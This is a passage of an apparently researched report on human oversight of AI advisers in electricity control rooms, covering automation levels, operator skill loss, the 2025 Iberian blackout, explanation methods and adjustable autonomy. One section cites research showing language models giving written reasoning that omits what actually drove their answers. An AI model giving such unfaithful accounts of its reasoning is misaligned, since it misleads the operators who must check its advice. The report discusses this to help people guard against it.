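Stewart and colleagues recommend matching the level of human oversight to the consequences of a system's actions. For example, a system that writes outage messages to customers can run by itself, but one that controls a transmission breaker should work under human supervision. Current practice in Texas is consistent with this. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools already in use at the company, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load.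 One forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices. Neither chooses actions on the grid, though ERCOT sees potential for tools that make real-time recommendations to operators.

### Setting authority for each stage

A single label such as "semi-automatic" doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For deciding and acting, the paper uses a ten-level scale adapted from Sheridan and Verplank (1978).

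| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
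| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

The simulator that grid operators use today does a great deal of analysis, but decision-making stays at level 1 because the operator has to think of every option. Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness and skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Where those consequences are serious, they favour more automation for gathering and analysing information than for deciding.

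The 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper defines three levels of AI for aviation. Level 1 is assistance, where the system supports a person's analysis (1A) or decision (1B). Level 2 is human-AI teaming, where the system also carries out actions, either under the person's direction (2A) or in a collaboration in which the two can adjust who does what (2B). Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person steps in only after an alert (3A) or has no supervising role (3B).

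Three versions of a congestion adviser fit the two schemes roughly as follows. All three gather and analyse information automatically. The last column is an analogy, because EASA did not write its levels for grids.

| Version | Ten-level scale | EASA's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Shows three switching actions; the operator picks one and does the switching | 3 | 1B, assistance |
| Proposes one action and sends the commands once the operator approves | 5 | 2A, teaming |
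| Switches by itself and then informs the operator, who steps in only after an alert | 7 | 3A, advanced automation |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose the operator is on the phone to a neighbouring control centre and misses a message from the adviser. At level 5 the grid stays as it is, but at level 6 the system treats silence as consent and switches the line. Before choosing between the two levels, a company should ask whether an unchecked action or a missed action would do more harm. The answer may differ between decisions, and some designs let the level change during a shift.

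### What happens to operators' skills

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic objection to automating most of a job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial process control, but her argument applies readily to a control room:

1. Designers see people as unreliable and automate the tasks they know how to specify, which tend to be the routine ones.
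2. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not automate. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it cannot cope.
3. Taking over requires skill and knowledge, which people keep through practice. The automation now does the work that gave them the practice.
4. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. They build it by making decisions and seeing the results, so someone who has only been watching needs time to rebuild it during an emergency.
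5. People are poor at watching a display on which little happens, and their attention fades after about half an hour. An alarm can help, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails.
6. Operators therefore face the hardest cases with the least preparation. The most reliable automation may call for the most training, because people so rarely have to step in.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Ten operators deal with 400 overloads a year, or 40 each. An automatic system takes over the 90% that are routine, which leaves:

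400 × 10% = 40 overloads a year, or 4 for each operator.

Each operator now gets a tenth of the practice, and the remaining cases are the unusual ones.

The FirstEnergy operators in 2003, who did not know that their alarms had stopped, illustrate step 5. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the person supervising it cannot fully check its decisions in real time. That person can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

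Operators lose less practice with a level 3 adviser than with an automatic system, because they still choose and carry out the action. But they lose practice in finding possible actions, which experienced operators currently do from memory. A new recruit who has always been shown three options may never learn to find them. Companies can limit the loss by having operators work some cases without the tool, on a simulator or during quiet shifts.

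### Evidence for and against the trade-off

People who only watch automation can lose awareness and skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a simulated navigation task in which an expert system gave advice and then failed. Participants who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had noticed the relevant information but understood it less well than people who had done the task by hand.

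Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation, which combines stage and level, and tested how performance changed with rank. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when a design went from supporting analysis to selecting actions. All three versions of the congestion adviser automate some action selection, including the one that only shows three options.

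Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether this trade-off occurs in real control rooms. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* describes how licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator, with different degrees of automation. The predicted trade-off did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex plants should not rely on a model drawn largely from simpler laboratory tasks.

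Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the nuclear study had not properly tested the trade-off. They objected to the type of automation and to how the study measured situation awareness, and noted that it did not measure routine performance. The study might also have been too small to detect an effect. They read the operators' own ratings as some support for the trade-off.

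Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Nuclear crews train for failures, follow written procedures and check each other's work, while many laboratory participants worked alone on a task they had just learned. A full control room also gives operators other signs that something is wrong. These differences are good reasons to expect professional crews to recover better than students. But the null result came from a study that may have been too small, so it does not rule out the risk, though the critics who questioned the study's size were defending their own finding.

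Neither kind of study measures the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The experiments last hours or days, and the nuclear operators had learned their work before they used the automation in the simulator. Operators who have used an adviser for ten years could perform quite differently. A company should treat the trade-off as a risk to test with its own crews, and keep testing once they are used to the tool.

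### When events outrun people

The best argument for giving machines more authority is that some events develop too fast for people to handle. The operator in the overloaded-line example has time to check several actions, but if the deadline were 20 seconds away, asking for approval would only delay the action.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 involved decisions at both speeds. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the expert panel's final report. The times in the timeline below come from the investigation, but the last column is a judgement based on the time available.

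| Time | What operators or equipment had to do | Time available | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening before to late morning | Decide whether to replace an unavailable power station | Hours | People |
| 12:03–12:22 | Damp two episodes of oscillation | Minutes | People, under pressure |
| 12:22–12:32 | Restore a safe voltage margin | About 10 minutes | People with fast, accurate tools |
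| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Counter the first rise in voltage | Under a minute | Automatic equipment, or people with a prepared response |
| 12:32:57–12:33:21 | Stop the chain of disconnections | 24 seconds | Automatic equipment only |

**Hours.** A power station in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening of 27 April 2025. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that another station replaced it overnight. In the morning, the Spanish network company ran security assessments and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled on 28 April than on any other day recorded in 2025.

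EPRI is a non-profit research institute for the power industry. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for its review, and both had an interest in how the investigation judged power stations. The review also used the panel's earlier factual report because the final one was not yet available. Even so, operators and planners had hours to consider the number of power stations. A tool that warned of a thin voltage margin could have helped them without any authority to act.

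**Minutes.** The first oscillation began at 12:03 and the second at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France reduced the flow between the two countries, reconnected lines and changed how their direct-current link operated. The oscillations subsided, but the measures raised the voltage in Spain. An AI adviser would have been useful if it had shown operators both effects before they acted.

Conventional tools can be too slow for such a sequence. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected 5 lines and twice changed a voltage setting on the direct-current link. Software that analyses possible failures typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, so its latest results may not reflect changes operators have since made to the grid. EPRI notes that the published investigations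 did not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

A trained model could in principle update its advice faster, but this was the first European blackout of its kind, so a model would have had no earlier example to learn from. Operators also lacked much simpler help. pv magazine reports that they could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. Reactive power is the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that does no useful work but affects voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Calculating the gap doesn't require AI, because it only involves subtracting one number from another once the measurements are available.

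Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in 78 seconds. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW from 12:32:00, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Overvoltage protection then disconnected other plants, which reduced absorption further and raised the voltage again.

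*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, reports that the voltage was above 110% of its reference value for 16 seconds. Europe's incident classification scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. An operator who waited that long would have acted after the collapse.

The panel recommended that network companies control shunt reactors automatically and that generators adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible. It also called for alarm settings that account for rapid voltage changes, as Enlit reports. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the recommended solutions "already technologically deployable". A controller that connects a reactor when voltage passes a threshold needs no learned model, and engineers can test it like a relay. The blackout therefore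 supports automating more actions that take seconds, but it is weak evidence for giving AI authority over them.

Fast automation also made the blackout worse. The panel found faulty protection settings, some of which were too low, so generators disconnected too early. Some did so without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Automatic load shedding could not stop the collapse, and EPRI warns that it can sometimes make high voltage worse. Giving machines more authority would have helped only if engineers had also chosen the right rules.

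### Keeping the final decision human

Operators have information that their software lacks. Stewart and colleagues describe an incident in which a woman climbed onto an energised transformer, and operators had to cut the power quickly to protect her, which caused a local outage. A model trained on currents and voltages would have had no basis for recommending that. Field crews, police and neighbouring companies also telephone operators about events that sensors register only later, or sometimes not at all.

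Some decisions also weigh one group's interests against another's. Californian utilities cut power in dry, windy weather to keep their lines from starting wildfires. The people who lose power may include patients who depend on medical equipment at home. Stewart and colleagues suggest designing an AI system's objectives to put safety first. That would settle clear cases in advance, but someone would still have to decide how likely a fire must be before a utility cuts off a town. A company should be able to name the person who made that choice and can explain it to the people affected.

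High average accuracy is a weak reason to remove the operator from the decision. Stewart and colleagues mention recommendations that prove correct 99% of the time in a pilot as an example of a criterion for moving to automatic action. If a system made 20 recommendations a day, a number invented for this example, it would still produce:

20 × 1% = 0.2 wrong recommendations a day, or one every five days.

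Most of those errors might be harmless. But if they cluster in unusual grid states, the system will be least reliable when a mistake could spread furthest. An operator who checks each action can catch some errors, though people also accept wrong advice.

However, human approval can become a formality. Operators who must approve dozens of actions without time to check them carry responsibility for decisions they did not really make. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company that leaves the final decision to operators must therefore give them enough time to make it and accept that they will sometimes reject good advice.

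When an action must happen within seconds, people can decide in advance. Engineers can set the voltage at which a reactor connects, and operators can arm the automatic scheme in the morning when they expect a difficult afternoon. They can also decide how many reactors to leave available and when to disarm the scheme for maintenance. Congestion usually leaves more time. An operator with 15 minutes to act and a simulator to check each option can choose among three proposed actions, so a company gains little by letting the adviser switch lines on its own.

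## Explaining a recommendation so that an operator can check it in time

Operators who make the final decision must be able to recognise bad advice before the deadline. Most explanation methods come from machine-learning research, where the usual aim is to find out why a model produced a particular output. An operator with an overloaded line more urgently needs to know whether the proposed action will work on the grid as it is now. A method that explains the model's output well can still be of little help with that.

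### Who needs an explanation

Mussi and colleagues mention that supervisors, managers, clients and regulators need to understand the system as well as operators, because they have to decide whether to use it or work out what happened after an accident. Operators may not need to understand the underlying algorithm, provided its actions are safe. The table gives a typical question for each of five groups.

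| Person | Typical question | Time available | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Will this action work, and could it overload something else? | Minutes | Predicted flows beside today's limits |
| Shift supervisor | Should the crew keep using the tool this afternoon? | Minutes to hours | Age of the data, known faults |
| Engineer | Why does the model choose this action in states like this one? | Days | Tests with altered inputs |
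| Regulator | Under what conditions has the company shown that the tool works? | Weeks or months | Test results, stated limits of use |
| Accident investigator | What data did the system use, and what was on the screen? | Months | Saved inputs, model version, display records |

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish two requirements for automation in nuclear plants. Comprehensibility means that operators can understand and predict what the automation does. Traceability means that licence holders and regulators can establish how and why a failure occurred. A system could meet one requirement without the other, for example with a clear display that leaves no record or a complete log that takes a specialist two days to read.

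The report uses the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the danger of hiding automation, which can spare people unnecessary detail only while it works. Boeing designed a flight-control function called MCAS to work without the pilots noticing it. When a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the crews had to work out the cause while losing control. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

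Explanations usually give the reasons for a proposal after the system has made it. Transparency means showing, while the system works, what it is doing, what it expects and where its limits lie. Mussi and colleagues suggest that designers explain mainly what the screen does not already show. If the screen shows a switching plan, for instance, the operator may still want to know the plan's goal, the trade-offs behind it or the limits it must respect.

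### A proposal with a mistake in it

The overloaded-line example can show what each method reveals. As before, line 1 has failed and line 2 carries 1,150 A, above its rating of 1,000 A, which leaves the operator 15 minutes to decide. The new numbers are also invented. An AI adviser compares two switching actions:

- Action A moves 250 A from line 2 to line 3. Line 2 falls to 900 A, and line 3 rises from 600 A to 850 A.
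- Action B moves 200 A from line 2 to line 4. Line 2 falls to 950 A, and line 4 rises from 500 A to 700 A, well below its limit of 900 A.

The adviser proposes action A because it leaves more room on line 2. But the adviser still uses a limit of 900 amps for line 3. That morning, a maintenance crew took some equipment at one end of line 3 out of service, which lowered the limit to 800 amps. The control room's simulator has the new limit. Under that limit, action A would overload line 3 by 50 amps.

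### What each method shows the operator

**Feature attribution** divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose the adviser gives each action a score from 0 to 100. Action A scores 40 on average and 90 today. An attribution might divide the difference like this:

40 (average) + 30 (current on line 2) + 15 (line 1 out of service) + 5 (low load on line 3) = 90.

One common method calculates these shares with Shapley values, which come from game theory. It measures how much the output changes when an input is added to different combinations of the other inputs, and averages the results. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations (2²⁰), so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. The operator can read the resulting chart in about half a minute. In this case, every entry would look sensible because the adviser used the right inputs, but the chart would not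 show that one of the limits was out of date.

**Contrastive explanations** give the reason for recommending option A over option B. Here, the reason is that option A brings line 2 down to 900 A and option B only to 950 A. This is true and quick to read, but it leaves out the problem on line 3. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that such explanations are persuasive by design. They give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, but seldom mention the drawbacks of the recommended option or the advantages of the others.

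A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different recommendation. An operator who knew about the maintenance would find it very useful to know that the adviser would propose B if line 3's limit were below 850 A. But many counterfactuals are true at once, and the software could just as well report an unhelpful one, such as that the adviser would propose B if action A took longer than 15 minutes. Designers can make a useful explanation more likely by having the software always report the equipment limit that comes closest to changing the recommendation.

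**Models that people can read** do not need a separate explanation. An engineer who reads a short list of rules may find the 900 A limit in one of them. Miller cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. He replies that a readable model alone is not decision support, because the operator still has to work out the options and their consequences. Reading rules also takes time that an operator may not have, so this method suits engineers better than operators.

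Hierarchical models offer a compromise, in which a high-level part of the system sets a goal and lower-level parts choose the steps. In an example from Mussi and colleagues, the instruction is to reduce the load in a region by 20%, and the system explains how local generators and rerouted power would achieve it. The operator can check whether the goal makes sense and then look at any step that seems odd. Developers still have to show that these models can handle networks with very many possible actions.

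**Stated uncertainty** helps most with forecasts. If the adviser forecasts a current between 1,050 A and 1,250 A on a line this afternoon, the operator can prepare for the higher figure. A "90% confident" label is useful only if about 90 out of 100 such recommendations are right, which engineers have to check against past cases. Even then, the adviser in the example could report high confidence in action A, because its uncertainty estimate would be based on the same outdated limit.

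An operator can test the advice by simulating the action, without an explanation of the model. The simulator calculates the power flows that would follow the recommended switching and checks whether they stay within limits. This takes longer than reading a chart, but it answers the operator's question directly. It also works for any adviser, including one whose internal calculations nobody understands.

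**Ecological interface design** shows a system's physical limits and relationships on screen, so that operators can see which actions are possible. A grid display might show each line as a bar that ends at today's limit, with a shaded section for the current that a proposed action would add. If the action would move 250 A from line 2 to line 3 and overload line 3, the operator would see line 2's current fall and line 3's shaded section run past the end of its bar. An air traffic display could shade the headings that would bring an aircraft too close to another.

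An operator can read such a display in seconds, but engineers need much longer to work out which limits and relationships matter and to keep the data current. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues found that many laboratory studies had shown performance benefits from ecological interface design. Yet the nuclear industry had not widely adopted the method more than fifteen years after its introduction. One reason they gave was a shortage of studies in realistic conditions.

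### Which method reveals the mistake in time

Suppose the operator turns to the adviser's proposal at minute 6, after finding out what has failed and calling a neighbouring control centre. The table compares three ways of checking the proposal.

| Method | Finished at | What the operator learns | Does it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Minute 6½ | The adviser considered the overload, the failed line and the load on line 3 | No |
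| Contrastive explanation | Minute 7 | Action A leaves more room on line 2 than action B | No |
| Simulation | Minute 9 | Line 3 would carry 850 A against a limit of 800 A | Yes |

After the simulation, the operator has 6 minutes left. Simulating action B takes 3 more minutes and shows that it works, so the operator can order the switching at minute 12, 3 minutes before the deadline. The two faster methods could make the situation worse, because they give the operator correct reasons for an action that would overload line 3.

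The company can save time by having the software simulate both actions as soon as the adviser proposes them, so that the results are ready when the operator finishes the telephone call. With the ecological display described above, the operator would see the overload on line 3 almost at once.

Both solutions depend on the simulator having the correct limit. If the adviser and the simulator took their limits from the same outdated file, the simulation would confirm the mistake. Engineers should find out which data the two programs share, and display the source and age of any limit that an action nearly reaches. An operator who saw "line 3: 900 A, last updated yesterday" might remember the maintenance crew.

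The example favours simulation because the mistake lies in the consequences of the action. An engineer who wanted to know why the adviser kept proposing action A for weeks might learn more from feature attribution. For instance, a chart might show that the model relied heavily on the time of day, because operators in the training data often used that action in the evening.

### Evidence for and against several options

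Miller proposes a different kind of decision support called "evaluative AI". He compares two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against each idea. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, though their preference is weak evidence about operators with a deadline.

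An evaluative tool narrows the options to a manageable set or lets the user suggest some. It then presents the evidence on each option, including evidence against the one that looks best. For the overloaded line, it could display this:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A: move current to line 3 | Line 2 falls to 900 A | Line 3 rises to 850 A, above its limit of 800 A |
| B: move current to line 4 | Line 2 falls to 950 A; line 4 stays within its limit | Only 50 A to spare on line 2 |
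| C: change a power station's output | No switching needed | Takes 30 minutes, and the deadline is 20 minutes after the alarm |

The column of objections distinguishes this table from a contrastive explanation. To fill it, the software has to search for the worst consequence of every option, including the one it would have recommended. The entries come from simulation, so evaluative AI still needs a trustworthy source of evidence.

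Miller bases the idea on research into how experts decide. They tend to think of a likely option by intuition and then test it, much as grid operators simulate the action that worked last time. In a study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. A tool could support this by letting the operator enter an action first and then listing the objections to it.

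Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the "weight of evidence". For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the weight is:

log [P(*e* if *h* is true) ÷ P(*e* if *h* is false)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. In an invented example, an operator wonders whether the reading of 1,150 A shows a real overload or comes from a faulty sensor. A sensor at the other end of the line also shows about 1,150 A, which is 16 times as likely if the overload is real as if the sensor is faulty. The weight is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, or +4. The conductor has not warmed up as expected, which is half as likely if the overload is real, so its weight is −1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the total weight is +3, which multiplies the odds of a real overload by 2³ = 8.

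In Le and colleagues' experiments, participants made more accurate decisions with this approach than with recommendations, or with explanations alone. They also relied less on the AI, but they failed to follow it slightly more often when it was right (under-reliance). The method suits questions about what is true, such as whether a sensor has failed. Choosing a remedial action also involves costs and side effects, which a single weight cannot represent.

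Using evaluative AI takes more effort than accepting or rejecting one proposal. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, lists critical infrastructure among the suitable fields but warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. The approach suits congestion when the operator has 15 minutes to act and the software has already gathered the evidence. With 2 minutes left, an operator would probably be better off with one action that engineers have already prepared and tested. GridOptions, the tool already in use in a grid control room, follows the evaluative approach, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

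Another, simpler way to make people think before they accept advice is to require their own answer before showing them the recommendation. In experiments that Miller reviews, this slightly reduced participants' acceptance of wrong advice but did not significantly improve their overall performance, and they liked it less than the other designs. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so trained operators might respond differently. In a control room, answering first would also use up part of the 15 minutes.

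### True explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be one without being the other, and people are not good at telling the difference by reading it. Miller cites one experiment in which participants believed they understood a system after reading explanations that contained no useful information.

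Engineers can test faithfulness by changing the input that an explanation names. Suppose the adviser's explanation for action A is that line 3 has spare capacity. An engineer runs a copy of the adviser with line 3's limit lowered to 800 A. If the copy still proposes action A, spare capacity was probably not the reason. The model may have learned that action A usually follows the loss of line 1 and ignored the limit.

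An explanation can be faithful to the adviser's reasoning even when the advice is bad. For example, the adviser might truthfully report that it chose action A because line 3 would stay below 900 A, yet the action would overload the line. Engineers need faithful explanations to repair the model. Operators benefit from them too, but they also need to know whether the stated facts are right.

Language models easily produce convincing text. In a typical design, one model chooses the switching action and a language model writes a paragraph about it for the operator, without direct access to the first model's calculations. Given the proposal and some grid data, the language model can write that action A "keeps all neighbouring lines within their limits" because such sentences often accompany switching proposals.

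Letting the language model choose the action itself would not solve the problem, because its explanation may still leave out what influenced the choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but the reasoning they wrote almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may behave differently, so a company would have to test the one it plans to use.

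A company can reduce the risk by having separate software check the text before it appears. The software would compare every line name, current and limit with the simulator's results and withhold any sentence that did not match. It could not easily verify claims about why the model chose an action, so the display should omit them or label them as unconfirmed. For urgent decisions, a fixed sentence with figures from the simulator is safer. An operator who reads "After action A: line 2 at 900 A of 1,000 A, line 3 at 850 A of 800 A" can see immediately that line 3 would exceed its limit.

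### Advice that matches the controller's own method

Another way to make advice easier to accept, which air traffic researchers have studied, is to propose what the controller would have done anyway. They call the match between a machine's solution and a person's own way of solving the problem "strategic conformance". A familiar action needs less explanation because the controller already knows the reasons for it.

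In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested the idea with 16 professional controllers, who kept aircraft apart in a simulator. Leonardo Times, an aerospace magazine, describes the design. The researchers first recorded how each controller solved a set of conflicts. Later the controllers saw the same conflicts with suggestions they believed came from automation. Half the suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's different solution that also worked.

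Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page about the follow-up project. One possible reason is that controllers don't solve the same conflict the same way every time. Another is that they distrust advice because they think it comes from a machine. Westin, Borst and Hilburn set out to test both explanations, along with the effect of the display, with 14 controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

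If controllers turn down almost a quarter of their own workable solutions, a company could not conclude from a similar rejection rate alone that the advice in a grid control room was bad. The effect of conformance may also vary between groups. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that nine trainee controllers also accepted matching advice more often, but the effect was not statistically significant, and a study this small could easily have missed a real one.

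MAHALO, a later European project, combined conformance with transparency and used machine learning to generate the advice. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sets out the combinations with some blunt labels:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Low conformance** | "Stupid AI": strange advice, for no clear reason | "Peculiar AI": strange advice, for a clear reason |
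| **High conformance** | "Confusing AI": the right advice, for no clear reason | "Perfect AI": the right advice, for a clear reason |

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership for air traffic research, describes a system that learned from controllers' performance, strategies and physiological data. Italian and Swedish controllers tested it in real-time simulations. Its advice followed a model of the individual controller, a model of the group average or an optimised model. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* lists three levels of transparency: a simple line showing the proposed course, a more detailed diagram, and the diagram with text.

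Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli report that conformance affected how well 34 controllers resolved the conflicts and how they responded to the advice, including whether they accepted it. This supports treating conformance as a separate design choice. Otherwise, a company could credit a clear diagram with an effect that came from familiar advice.

The labels in the table equate conforming advice with right advice, which is risky. If the controller's habit is wrong for the situation, an adviser that copies it will repeat the mistake and make the controller more confident in it. In the overloaded-line example, an operator who usually chose action A would find the faulty proposal especially convincing. Conforming advice also helps operators least in unfamiliar grid states, where they have no established method for it to match. A company could first use a simulator to find safe actions and then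 use conformance only to choose among them, so that operators still get a familiar option.

### Where transparency helped and where it did not

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments on automation that shows its workings. They searched for studies published from 2000 to early January 2021 and narrowed 1,575 papers down to 17. The results depended on what people had to do.

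| Task | Studies | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals | 6 | People were generally better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones, with no added workload; response times varied |
| Supervise the system and intervene | 5 | Awareness and performance tended to improve, with some exceptions |
| Only watch the system | 6 | No clear pattern |

A congestion adviser that leaves the choice to the operator belongs in the first row, where the findings are most encouraging. Three studies found better decisions about proposals, and one found no difference. In another experiment, pilots checked the system's plans less when it showed more of its workings. The review doesn't establish whether they had already found their answers in the display or had come to trust the system too much.

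Two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display longer when it contained more symbols. In the other, they had more text to read while supervising a robot. The other studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. Extra information can save effort if it replaces a calculation or search that people would otherwise do themselves.

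Most participants were students or members of the public, and more than half the studies concerned military tasks. The review counts four studies with experts, but two of those tested car drivers. Only two are known to have used professional operators, one with nuclear crews and the other with airline pilots. The average result is therefore weak evidence of how a grid operator with ten years' experience would respond.

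Eight of the studies based their displays on Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, a model developed for the US military that divides information into three levels. For action A, the first level would show the proposed switching, the second the reason for it, and the third the expected flows and their uncertainty. The operator could notice the overload on line 3 only at the third level. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe criticise the model because different experiments put different information on the same level, which makes the results hard to combine. They think it is too early to treat the model as validated.

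In van de Merwe's more recent thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 professional navigators supervised a ship's automatic collision-avoidance system. The amount of information about the system's reasoning affected their situation awareness and performance but not their workload. In 2025, Mussi and colleagues still described the evidence on response time, workload and awareness as limited.

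The most realistic experiments took place in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of them, all with licensed crews. The first two tested automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. The transparent version showed automatic actions next to the component on the normal displays, gave further details on dedicated screens and, in some conditions, added spoken messages. With this version, crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations, completed more of their goals and reported less workload. In the second experiment, their situation awareness also improved when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

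The third experiment tested automation that carried out whole procedures during a reactor start-up. Separate displays showed its current step, its past actions and any alerts. These displays did not improve the crews' awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals, and the crews detected fewer deviations and verified less information. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews may have struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and the displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

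The third experiment changed both the type of automation and the way the crews saw it, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit. But an AI adviser that plans a sequence of switching actions is more like the procedure automation than like a single controller. In a crowded grid control room, another screen for explanations could also remove the benefit. It would be safer to draw the adviser's predicted flows on the grid display that operators already watch, and keep feature attributions and long texts for the engineers who study the model afterwards.

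## Letting operators change how much the system does

A system that proposes a switching action and waits for approval works well when an operator has one overload and 15 minutes to decide. It works less well in a storm, when several lines may fail within an hour, or on a quiet night, when most approvals are routine. With adjustable autonomy, the system's authority can change during operation. An operator could let it switch lines in one district during a storm and withdraw that permission in the morning.

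*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written at the Dutch network company TenneT, describes the first AI tools in grid control rooms as assistants that send one-way recommendations. Most of the evidence on changing how much authority a machine has therefore comes from simulations, competitions, aviation and, in one detailed case, office software.

### Who changes the level

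Automation is adaptable if the operator changes its level, such as by pressing a button that lets the system carry out switching. It is adaptive if the software changes the level itself, using a rule or a measurement such as the number of active alarms. In a mixed-initiative system, either the operator or the software can start the change.

With adaptable automation, operators change the level of automation themselves, so they know about each change. But this gives them another task, often when they are busiest. Adaptive automation removes that task by adjusting the level automatically, but the changes can surprise people. A mixed-initiative system, in which either the operator or the software can initiate a change, needs a rule for when they disagree. A cautious rule would let the software request less authority but allow only the operator to grant it more.

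Hilburn, Jorna and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Adaptive Air Traffic Control (ATC) Decision Aiding on Controller Mental Workload*, gave air traffic controllers a tool for planning aircraft descents. Physiological measurements indicated a lower workload when the tool was available only in heavy traffic than when it was always available. This supports adjusting help to demand, but it does not show whether the controllers would have noticed a mistake by the tool.

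The kind of task also matters. In a simplified air traffic simulation, Kaber, Wright and colleagues (2005, *Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions*) tested automation that switched on and off. People coped better when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed the situation or made decisions. A company that wants to try adaptive automation could therefore start with the displays, for example by hiding minor alarms when many arrive at once.

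Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) compared adaptable automation, where the operator sets the level of automation, with adaptive automation, where the system sets it, in a simulation of several uncrewed vehicles. People who set the level themselves had a higher workload but detected more changes and were more confident in their decisions. None of these experiments took place in a grid control room, and they do not show which arrangement would work best there.

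### Giving orders in advance

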